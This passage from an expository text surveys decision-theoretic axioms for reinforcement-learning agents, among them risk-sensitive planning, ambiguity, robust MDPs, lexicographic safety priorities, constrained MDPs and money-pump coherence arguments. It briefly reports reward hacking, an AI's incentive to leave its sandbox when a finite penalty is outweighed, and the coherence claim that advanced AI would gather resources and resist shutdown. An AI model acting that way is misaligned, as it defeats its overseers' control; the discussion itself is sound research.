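Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify which criteria a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They prove that any such criterion must satisfy a form of independence, and that adding the same amount to every return must never reverse its preferences.

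The planner needs the second property because it works backward from the end and chooses each action without information about how much reward the agent will have collected by that point. Square-root utility lacks this property. An agent with no reward so far prefers a certain 3 to an even chance of 0 or 9, since √3 is about 1.73 and the gamble's expected utility is 1.5. If it has already collected 100, it prefers the gamble, which now has an expected utility of about 10.22, compared with 10.15 for the certain 3. A plan that assumed either case would be wrong for the other.

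According to the theorem, the only continuous criteria that have both properties are the expected return and the exponential utilities, or criteria that rank policies in the same way as one of these. A risk-averse exponential utility has the form u(G) = 1 − e^(−aG), where G is the return and a is a positive number. If an agent collects r and then G, its utility is

1 − e^(−a(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−ar)) + e^(−ar) × u(G)

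Exponential utility has the form that memorylessness requires, with a multiplier of e^(−ar). The agent's Arrow-Pratt risk aversion is a at every level of past reward, so planning doesn't depend on that level. When returns are normally distributed, this utility ranks policies by their mean return minus a/2 times the variance of their returns, so a designer who wants a variance penalty can sometimes have one without giving up independence.

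Discounting changes the result because a later gamble has smaller stakes when viewed from the start. Marthe and colleagues note that exponential utility then loses the property it needs. A planner can still use exponential utility by changing the exponent at each step, but the resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

The theorem also limits distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the probability distribution of its return from each state instead of only the average. Marthe and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of these distributions doesn't add to the continuous criteria that backward planning can optimise exactly. The distributions do help with evaluating a given policy. If a program summarises each distribution by N equally weighted values, its error in measuring CVaR is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps divided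 by N. In a chain of 70 steps, the measured errors followed this pattern and stayed below the bound.

### Keeping track of the past return

The limits above apply to planners that use only the original state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a number called stock to the state. Without discounting, stock is a starting value chosen by the designer plus the rewards so far. If the number of steps is also fixed, a planner can then find the best policy for any utility function of the return.

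In one example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses utility in proportion to how far its stock ends from zero. If it starts with a stock of −3, the best policy collects three apples and stops. The same trained agent collects two if it starts with −2. The researchers also trained a single agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

CVaR isn't an expected utility, but a method from 2011 by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott turns it into a family of them. For a threshold b, the agent maximises the expected value of

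b + (1/τ) × min(G − b, 0)

This utility is flat above the threshold and falls steeply below it. Trying every threshold and keeping the best result gives the highest achievable CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that trying a fine enough grid of thresholds over a wide enough range comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

The method also shows why CVaR violates independence. The agent has an ordinary utility function for each problem, but the function changes from one problem to the next. In Allais's first choice, the best threshold is 100 million, so B loses 10 million for its 1 per cent chance of paying nothing. In the second choice, the best threshold is 0, and no outcome can fall below it.

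A similar trick handles the variance penalty. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed target c, so the best score is the highest expected value of G − λ(G − c)² over all policies and targets. In the earlier example with λ = 4, the best target is 1. After a first reward of 1, taking another 1 scores 2 − 4 = −2, while taking 0 scores 1, so the agent now keeps to its plan. It stays consistent as long as it doesn't change the target partway through.

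Endless tasks are harder. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, and its goal is to maximise the chance of a return above zero. With a discount factor below 1, waiting shrinks the return but never to zero, so waiting one more step always seems as good as stopping. If the planner breaks this tie in favour of waiting, the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a small change in the distribution of returns cause only a proportionally small change in the score. The larger state also makes learning harder, since the agent must learn what to do at every level of past reward, and Marthe and colleagues describe such algorithms as much more computationally demanding.

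Seeking risk can be useful. A program that searches for new mathematical algorithms can throw away its failures, so it may do best to maximise the average of its best results.

### Savage's theorem: deriving the probabilities

So far the agent has known the probabilities. A robot that has just arrived in a town doesn't know how often the bridge there is open, so the river road isn't a lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Savage dealt with this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

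His framework has states, outcomes and acts. A state is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, such as "the bridge is open". It differs from the state in an MDP, which the agent can usually observe. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, taking the river road gives "on time" if the bridge is open and "late" if it is raised. The agent has preferences among acts but is given no probabilities.

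The sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. If two acts have the same outcome in every state outside some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on those shared outcomes. For example, if two plans have the same outcomes at weekends, the robot should rank them only by their weekday outcomes.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy this principle, completeness, transitivity and several further conditions, then there is a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome such that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation. The probabilities essentially come from bets. If the owner would rather win a prize when the bridge is open than have a known 60 per cent chance of winning it, her probability for "open" is above 0.6. One of Savage's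 further conditions makes this comparison meaningful by requiring her to bet on the same event whether the prize is a cake or a car.

Savage also needed infinitely many states, so that he could divide events as finely as he liked. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann avoided this in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) by letting acts have lotteries as their outcomes. They compared events with unknown probabilities to a horse race and those with known probabilities to a roulette wheel. The wheel's probabilities provide a scale for measuring the unknown ones. The proof is much shorter than Savage's and relies mainly on ordinary independence, applied to mixtures of acts.

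*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) takes the payoffs as given and derives only the probabilities. Its agent must judge whether each contract, which pays a stated amount for each possible event, is better or worse than a guaranteed payoff of zero.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle in 1961 with the following example. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person draws one ball and wins 100 euros if it has the right colour.

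| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assign probabilities to the colours, the first preference means that red is more likely than black. The second means that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, so black is more likely than red. A more curved utility function can't remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

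The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Yellow pays nothing in the first two bets and 100 euros in the other two, and changing this shared outcome reverses the preference. People seem to dislike bets whose chances they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this attitude. In their theory, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of probability distributions. It calculates the expected utility of each act under every distribution in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the set covers every possible mixture of balls, the last column of the table gives these lowest values, and choosing by them produces Ellsberg's pattern. Helzner regards maxmin as a plausible standard for how to choose, but treats prospect theory only as a description of what people do.

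The maxmin rule violates independence, as a coin toss shows. Under the rule, betting on black is worth nothing, and so is betting on yellow. But if the person chooses between them by tossing a coin, the chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the urn contains, which is as good as betting on red. Independence requires that a mixture of two equally good options be just as good as each of them, but here the mixture is better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with options whose value doesn't depend on the unknown state.

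The coin also gives an argument against ambiguity aversion. Someone who can choose between black and yellow can toss a coin to decide, which gives her the same chance of winning as a bet on red, so it is hard to see why she should pay extra to bet on red. The argument is weaker when somebody else chooses the colour.

### Planning for the worst model or for the average one

A robust Markov decision process applies the maxmin idea to sequences of choices. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them. The overview *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) builds robust planning on the classical backward method. In the usual version, the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

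V(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of the minimum, over all allowed probabilities P, of the expected value of r + γV(s′)

In the earlier example, the bridge was open half the time, so the river road was worth 54 and the park 49.5. If the robot knows only that the bridge is open with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the river road is worth between 46.8 and 61.2. The robust robot goes through the park because the river road's worst case, 46.8, is below the park's 49.5.

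A Bayesian robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible models, called a prior, and averages over them. If it gives equal weight to every value between 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the river road is worth 54 again, so it takes that route. It updates the distribution as it sees the bridge open or raised. Unlike the robust robot, it obeys Savage's axioms.

Each treatment replaces the original difficulty with another. The robust robot's choice depends only on whether its set includes probabilities below 0.375, however far-fetched, while the Bayesian robot's choice depends on how its prior weighs them. A badly chosen prior can keep its estimates wrong for a long time. The minimum in the Bellman equation also assumes that the worst case can occur separately at every state. If dry weather opens the bridge but crowds the park, the two worst cases never happen together, so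 the robust robot plans for a combination that can't occur.

The same approach can guard against a faulty reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats the designer's reward as a stand-in for what she wants. Its algorithm updates the policy against a worst-case reward to discourage the agent from exploiting the difference between the two.

### Why optimism can pay

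The robust robot also never finds out how often the bridge is open, because it always goes through the park. A Bayesian agent that planned for its whole life would count what it might learn from the river road as part of that route's value. But this computation is infeasible in complicated environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents therefore plan over much shorter periods, such as one game of Pac-Man instead of a thousand, and may keep a bad policy because trying something new is rarely worthwhile within one game.

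One proposed agent considers a set of possible environments, assumes the most favourable one, and follows the best policy for it. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that averages evenly over each range chooses the first, because its average is 0.75 and the second's is 0.525. The optimistic agent tries the second because it might return 0.85. It would never try an option with a range of 0 to 0.3, whereas an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty might.

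Optimism works because the agent learns when its expectations fail. Suppose the set of environments is finite and contains the true one, and every environment in it is deterministic. The agent acts on the most favourable environment that fits what it has seen. Either things go as well as it expected, or an observation contradicts that environment and the agent discards it. This can happen at most once for each false environment in the set. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents eventually act as well as possible for finite sets and for certain infinite ones.

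The number of possible environments can be very large. If each of ten streets may be open or closed, there are 1,024 possible towns. Sunehag and Hutter obtain better bounds by building environments from partial rules called laws. The ten streets need only 20 laws, such as "the third street is closed", and an observation that refutes one law rules out half of the towns.

In random environments, agents commonly keep a confidence interval around each transition probability and plan as if the most favourable values were true. The intervals narrow with experience, which corrects unjustified optimism. According to Neustroev and de Weerdt's *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency*, every reinforcement learning algorithm known in 2020 to be provably efficient without a model of its environment relied on optimism.

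Sunehag and Hutter also show that the optimist gives up the axiom that an agent accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the other side. That axiom leads to a single probability distribution and a Bayesian agent. Under their looser axiom, an agent that rejects one side must accept the other, but it may accept both. It then has several probability distributions and accepts a bet if any of them favours it. Reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection gives the pessimist, which accepts a bet only if all of its distributions favour it.

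The optimist can lose money by accepting both sides of a bet. If the probability that the bridge is open could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the optimist will risk 1.5 euros to win 1 on "open", and will do the same on "raised". Taking both bets at once guarantees a loss of 50 cents. Sunehag and Hutter reply that a learning agent takes one action at a time, and that it may discover the result of a bet only by taking it. Learning that result early can be worth more than the money the agent loses on the bet.

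None of this contradicts the mathematics of expected utility. A Bayesian agent with unlimited computation has, by definition, the highest expected return under its own prior. The optimist's advantage is a guarantee that holds whichever environment in the set is the true one. Sunehag and Hutter prove that a Bayesian agent also ends up acting nearly optimally if its prior gives the true environment some weight and is optimistic enough, but that the first condition alone isn't sufficient.

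The guarantee has a serious gap, because it covers only how well the agent acts given what has already happened. An agent that destroys itself early can still satisfy it, since it makes no further mistakes. An optimistic robot that thinks a frozen river might hold its weight may drive onto the ice, and if the ice breaks, what it has learned is useless. Sunehag and Hutter suggest letting a pessimist first exclude every action that would be disastrous in some possible environment, then choosing optimistically among the rest. This fails when every action might be disastrous. In their example, one of two actions leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

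## Absolute priorities and incomparable options: doing without continuity or completeness

A rule like "never accept any extra chance of injury for the sake of speed" violates the continuity axiom, just as an absolute priority on undamaged parcels does. A large finite penalty can't reproduce this rule. If "on time" has utility 1, "late" 0 and "injury" −1,000,000, the robot will accept an almost one-in-a-million risk of injury to be on time. Setting the utility of injury to minus infinity doesn't work either, because every lottery with some chance of injury then has an expected utility of minus infinity. The robot is therefore indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone and a certainty of doing so.

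### Why one number is not enough

No other way of scoring options with a single number works either. Suppose a function V gave every combination of injury risk and speed a number, with higher numbers for better combinations. At each level of risk, the fast option would have a higher number than the slow one, and those two numbers would be the ends of an interval. A lower risk is always better, whatever the speed, so the whole interval for a 1 per cent risk would lie above the whole interval for a 2 per cent risk, and no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so V can't exist.

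The mathematician Melvin Hausner solved this problem in 1954 by replacing the single utility with a list, or vector, of utilities. The agent averages each entry separately and then compares the lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, preferring the list with the higher value at the first entry where they differ. In an example from *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), expected rewards of 5, 5 and 2 beat expected rewards of 5, 4 and 8 because the first entries tie and 5 is greater than 4 in the second.

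Hausner proved that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a vector utility of this kind represents them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the special case with one entry, which continuity guarantees. The vectors are less tightly fixed than ordinary utilities, because we can add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one, as well as rescaling each entry and adding constants. Adding that multiple leaves the preferences unchanged because the lower entry matters only when the higher ones tie.

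### Safety first as an axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't tell a designer how many entries to use. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which two are enough. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, here an injury, and assume:

- Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries.
- Continuity holds among lotteries that cannot lead to an injury.
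- Any lottery with some chance of injury, however small, is worse than every lottery with none. They call this axiom Safety First.

Independence extends the last condition to lotteries that all carry some risk of injury. A lottery with a 1 per cent chance of injury and one with a 2 per cent chance share a 1 per cent chance of injury, which independence lets us remove. What remains of the first lottery is free of injury and what remains of the second isn't, so the first is better. The agent therefore compares the probability of injury first, and considers anything else only if the probabilities are equal. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and an injury has the utility (−1, 0).

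For sequences of steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the axiom that past events don't affect the ranking of continuations. An injury then ends the episode and cancels whatever the robot earned before it. If a safe step has reward r and multiplier γ, and the lottery over continuations has utility (u₁, u₂), the utility of the whole is

First entry = u₁

Second entry = (1 + u₁) × r + γ × u₂

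Here 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the episode is safe. Suppose the robot earns 5 now, then has a 10 per cent chance of injury and a 90 per cent chance of a safe continuation worth 10. The continuation has utility (−0.1, 9). With γ = 0.9, the second entry of the whole episode's utility is (1 − 0.1) × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.6. This equals the full value of a safe episode, 14, times the 0.9 probability of safety.

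Their main result about behaviour is that a finite lexicographic MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, never randomises, and is best from every starting state. To find it, the planner works out the best achievable vector for each action and picks the action whose vector is lexicographically highest. These properties of ordinary MDPs therefore don't depend on continuity.

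However, the proof requires each entry's multiplier to be below 1. In the safety-first model, the multiplier for injuries is exactly 1 because a late injury is as bad as an early one, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that model when a task can go on forever. Discounting injuries too would meet the requirement, but would change the priority by making later injuries count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would prefer a 1.5 per cent chance of injury 100 steps from now to a 1 per cent chance now.

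### When the first priority crowds out the rest

The practical objection to absolute priorities is that lower ones may never matter. Suppose the robot has three routes:

| Route | Risk of injury | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 0.1% | 40 minutes |
| Main road | 0.2% | 25 minutes |
| Shortcut | 0.3% | 22 minutes |

A robot that gives safety absolute priority over speed takes the quiet streets, even if the trip would take four hours. Two routes rarely have exactly the same estimated risk, so speed almost never affects its choice. The difference in estimated risk that settles the choice may also be smaller than the error in the estimates. If the robot can stay in the depot, where it can't hit anyone, it will never make a delivery.

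One remedy is to allow some slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds the best achievable value for the first objective, keeps every action within a small margin of it, and chooses among those by the second objective. With a margin of 0.15 percentage points, our robot keeps both the quiet streets and the main road as options, then takes the main road because it is faster.

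But slack loses some of the consistency that the axioms provide. If roadworks close the quiet streets, the main road becomes the safest option, the shortcut comes within the margin, and the robot takes the shortcut. Closing a route that it wasn't going to use has changed its choice between the other two. In pairwise comparisons, the robot prefers the main road to the quiet streets, the shortcut to the main road, and the quiet streets to the shortcut, so its preferences form a cycle. When the margin applies at every step, small losses of safety also add up over a journey.

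Lower priorities have more influence on an agent's choices when it can fully satisfy the first one. An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so once it is right, the agent can turn to style. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) uses this to train language models for correctness, then sound reasoning, then conciseness. The usual method instead adds up weighted scores, so if correctness has a weight of 5 and conciseness a weight of 1, a gain of 0.5 in conciseness makes up for a fall of 10 percentage points in accuracy.

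Jang and colleagues instead train a separate specialist model for each of several goals. They check each answer from the model in training against the goals in order of priority, and the specialist for the first goal it falls short on corrects it. They then remove any parts of the correction that conflict with higher-priority specialists. With two specialists, the model kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9 per cent of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90 per cent of the accuracy gain, compared with about 57 per cent for the best alternative they tested. These results come from three mathematics benchmarks and one base model. Jang and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic that doesn't guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy.

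### Capping the expected cost

A constrained MDP limits harm instead of minimising it. The agent maximises expected return while keeping other expected totals, such as damage, within set caps. If the risk of injury is capped at 0.25 per cent, the robot takes the main road, the fastest permitted route. The designer has to choose the cap, but people often find a limit easier to state than an exchange rate.

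Caps on expected cost violate independence. Suppose the cap on damage is 10 per cent, and the robot maximises the time it saves.

| Option | Risk of damage | Minutes saved | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 15% | 30 | No |
| Safe route | 0% | 10 | Yes |
| Customer collects | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| Half fast route, half customer collects | 7.5% | 15 | Yes |
| Half safe route, half customer collects | 0% | 5 | Yes |

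The safe route ranks above the fast one because the fast one breaks the cap. When each is mixed evenly with "customer collects", both options are permitted and the fast one ranks higher, 15 minutes to 5. Independence requires the order to stay the same, since both routes were mixed in the same way. The order reverses because the cap applies to average risk. The chance that the customer collects the parcel herself lowers that average enough to permit a 15 per cent risk in the cases where she doesn't.

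Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and show that constrained MDPs violate continuity too. A route with exactly 10 per cent damage becomes forbidden if we mix in any chance of a worse one, so its value drops suddenly rather than gradually. Lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity, and Shakerinava and colleagues argue that this makes the optimal policies simpler.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that a constraint can cause a problem by making an agent's best policy in one state depend on how often it would have started in another. Suppose an agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step matters. On the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but lowers a constrained total by 1. On the right, it earns 1 and raises that total by 1. The total's expected value must be at least 0. If the agent starts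 on the left 60 per cent of the time, its best policy there is to move with probability 2/3, since 0.6 × (−2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. If it always starts on the left, it must always stay.

The policy also has to randomise. An agent that can't randomise has to stay on the left every time, which cuts its expected reward from 0.8 to 0.4. Szepesvári notes that randomising can be hard to defend to customers or to anyone investigating an accident. But allowing it makes planning easier, because linear programming can then find the best policy. If the policy can't be random, even checking whether one satisfies the constraints exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

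Adding λ times the constraint's reward to the main reward, as a penalty, can't always replace the constraint. In Szepesvári's example, moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every probability of moving earns the same, including those that break the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

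Algorithms can instead adjust λ during training, raising it when the policy breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that λ has to change faster than the policy. In a simple simulation with the speeds reversed, the policy swung back and forth between its extremes. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also reports that penalty methods often oscillate or satisfy constraints poorly. It applies constraints to language models with a method that maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above adjustable minimum levels.

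### Unbounded stakes and the St Petersburg gamble

Continuity also causes trouble when no single outcome is infinitely good or bad but there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can get. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, which *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as follows. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The expected payment is

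½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play.

With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a player who starts with nothing values the game at only 4 dollars. But if the prizes are raised to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, their logarithms double with each flip and the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit allows a gamble like this, because for every n there is some outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

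In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, every expected utility is finite if every lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose we extend the axioms to all infinite lotteries. Let S be a St Petersburg gamble in utilities, let A be a good outcome and let C be a worse one. Continuity requires some mixture of S and C to be exactly as good as A. But if we cut S off after enough flips and replace the later prizes with C, the shortened gamble has a finite expected utility as large as we like, and so does a mixture that gives a small chance of it and otherwise gives C. An agent that prefers S to each of these shortened gambles will therefore prefer every mixture with some chance of S to A. No mixture is then exactly as good as A, so continuity fails unless utilities have an upper limit. The same argument with losses shows that they also need a lower limit.

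Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that St Petersburg preferences are troubling because the gamble would have to be better than every prize it can pay, not because of infinite utility as such. No possible outcome would then have the same value as the gamble. These preferences also violate a version of the sure-thing principle for infinitely many cases. Suppose someone owns a ticket for the game. Whatever it pays, she would then prefer to give up the prize and 1 dollar for a new ticket. Yet before the coin is flipped, she would rather keep her ticket than pay 1 dollar to swap it for an equivalent one.

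Even without continuity, either the utilities or the lotteries must be restricted. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) proves that if preferences satisfy a form of independence that covers infinite mixtures, they can be represented by lexicographic lists of bounded numbers, though the lists may be infinitely long. The alternative is to restrict the lotteries. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms that allow unbounded utilities as long as every lottery they cover has a finite expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends several classical theorems to allow unbounded utility and distributions such as the normal.

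Reinforcement learning usually avoids infinite expected returns by discounting. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the value of a reward of 1 at every step forever. Consider a game that, with probability 1/2ⁿ for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, pays a reward of 1 per step for 2ⁿ steps. Its expected return is infinite without discounting, but about 6.8 with a discount factor of 0.99. The limit on rewards is also necessary, because rewards that doubled at every step would outgrow the discounting. Limiting the return affects ordinary choices too, since an agent with a return close to 100 has almost nothing left to gain, however much longer the rewards might continue.

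### When neither option is better

An agent with incomplete preferences has no judgement about some pairs of options, and the small-improvement test distinguishes this from indifference. Suppose the robot's owner prefers neither the fast route nor the slow one. We then improve the fast route slightly, for instance by raising its chance of being on time by 1 percentage point. If she was indifferent, she must now prefer the fast route, because it is better than the original, which was exactly as good as the slow one. If she still has no preference, the routes were incomparable for her. The improvement must be large enough for her to notice and care about, or a careless answer will look like incomparability.

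Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Under a weakened form of continuity, he showed that some utility function agrees with all the strict preferences the agent does have. But that function also ranks the options that the agent can't compare, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable continuity condition, there is a set of utility functions such that

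A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) under every function in the set

Suppose all the owner's utility functions assign 1 to "on time" and 0 to "damaged", but their values for "late" cover the whole range from 0.6 to 0.9. The fast route delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.85 and otherwise damages it, and the slow route is always late. The fast route's expected utility is 0.85, which is inside the slow route's range, so the two are incomparable. Raising the fast route's probability of being on time to 0.86 leaves them incomparable, as expected from the test, but at 0.91 the fast route is better under every function. If the owner were indifferent between the routes, their expected utilities would be equal under every function.

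The elicitation programs described earlier also used a range for the utility of "late", but that range reflected missing information and would narrow with more questions. An owner with incomplete preferences cannot give a more precise answer. A robot acting for her can rule out any route that is worse than another under every function, but it needs a further rule to choose among the rest.

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* relaxes both axioms at once. It assumes continuity only within part of the set of options, as the safety-first model does, and uses Aumann's result to cover incomplete preferences.

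### Several objectives at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, such as speed, safety and energy saving. One policy dominates another if it has at least as high an expected return on every objective and a higher one on at least one. The Pareto set contains the policies that no other policy dominates. Comparing policies by dominance is like using a set of utility functions, one per objective, so it leaves many pairs unranked.

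According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), researchers either combine the rewards into one weighted sum, which requires domain knowledge and a lot of tuning, or approximate the Pareto set by training with many different weights. The second approach lets the owner see the available trade-offs before choosing. But it works poorly for strict priorities, because finding the lexicographically best policy requires a dense and accurate map of the Pareto set, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of objectives grows.

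Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose a robot delivers medicine to two villages, and its owner cares about how many parcels reach the village that gets fewer.

| Plan | Parcels to north | Parcels to south | Parcels to the worse-served village |
|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| South only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of these three plans dominates another, but no weights make "both" the best. If the weights add up to 1, at least one village has a weight of 0.5 or more, so serving only that village scores at least 5, while "both" scores 4.

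Now let the robot toss a coin between "north only" and "south only". There are two ways to apply the owner's utility to the result:

- **Utility of the expected return:** the villages receive an average of 5 parcels each, so the coin toss is worth 5 and beats "both".
- **Expected utility of the return:** one village always receives nothing, so the coin toss is worth 0 and "both" is far better.

The first calculation makes sense if the robot repeats the plan every day and only the long-run totals matter. If the villages need the medicine today, the second is right. The two agree when utility is a weighted sum, because the order of averaging and adding then makes no difference. Otherwise, an algorithm that optimises the wrong one can recommend a plan that the owner would never accept. The utility of the expected return also violates independence. "North only" and "south only" are equally good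 by the owner's measure, so a mixture of them should be as good as either, but it scores 5 instead of 0.

Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's (2022) proof that vectors of Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than a single Markov reward can. They add that the extra goals must violate at least one of their axioms, so the added expressiveness is useful only if a designer has good reason to want those goals.

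### The case for a single number

Hausner's theorem implies that someone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence can avoid a single utility function only by treating some outcomes as infinitely more important than others. Few people behave this way. An owner who says that no delivery is worth any risk of injury still lets the robot out of the depot. She may actually accept a very high but finite exchange rate between injuries and deliveries, which a single utility function can represent. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice.

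A Pareto set only postpones the decision, since someone has to pick one policy from it. If the owner picks the main road from the three routes above and has a fixed exchange rate between risk and time, she values 0.1 percentage points of injury risk at between 3 and 15 minutes. Stating the rate beforehand would let other people examine it. Methods for single rewards are also simpler and better developed. Szepesvári reads the reward hypothesis partly as advice to concentrate on single-objective problems for now because that is the fastest way to make progress, though he doesn't think it should stop researchers from working on harder ones.

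In a known environment, a finite penalty can often reproduce an absolute priority. For the three routes, any penalty above 150 minutes per percentage point of injury risk makes the quiet streets the best choice. But a penalty large enough for one town may be too small for another, where a riskier route saves more time. This matters most when a designer can't predict how much an agent might gain by breaking a rule. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that an AI system's first priority should be to stay within a sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely. A system with a finite penalty for leaving would have reason to leave if the reward outside were large enough. With a lexicographic priority, no reward would be large enough, but the designer would still have to define correctly what counts as leaving.

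## Whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms

A designer can build an agent with absolute priorities or incomplete preferences, but some researchers argue that a capable agent would not stay that way. They say that any agent that violates the axioms will sometimes accept an avoidable loss, and that a sufficiently capable agent would stop doing so and then behave as if it maximised expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has defended versions of the argument since. Its supporters call it a coherence argument, and many conclude from it that advanced AI systems will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help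 with almost any goal.

### The money pump

The best-known way to exploit an agent is the money pump, which works on circular preferences. The delivery robot that decided by majority vote preferred the bridge to the park, the park to the ring road and the ring road to the bridge. Suppose it needs a permit for whichever route it takes. It has 10 euros and a permit for the bridge, and a dealer offers to exchange permits for 1 euro per swap.

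| Trade | Permit given up | Permit received | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Bridge | €10 |
| 1 | Bridge | Ring road | €9 |
| 2 | Ring road | Park | €8 |
| 3 | Park | Bridge | €7 |

The robot preferred to make each trade, yet it now has its original permit and 3 euros less. After ten trades it has no money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with apples, pears and quinces, and explains why the agent should care about the loss. If money buys fruit, and the agent prefers any fruit to none, then it has lost fruit it could have bought and gained nothing in return.

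The pump works only if the robot wants each swap enough to pay the fee, although the dealer can lower the fee if 1 euro is too much. The robot must also care only about the permit and the money it ends up with, and it must judge each offer without considering what it has already turned down or what it may be offered later.

The robot can avoid this particular money pump by looking ahead. Suppose it knows that the dealer will make these three offers and leave at the first refusal. It can predict that it would accept the third offer, because it prefers the bridge with 7 euros to the park with 8. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with the bridge and 7 euros, which it likes less than the ring road and 9 euros. So it makes the first trade and refuses the second, paying 1 euro for a permit it prefers to the one it had.

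The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a pump that works because the agent looks ahead. Suppose the robot has no permit yet and knows that it will get up to three chances to choose one:

1. It can buy a bridge permit for 1 euro, or wait.
2. It can take a free park permit, or wait.
3. It can take a free permit for either the ring road or the bridge.

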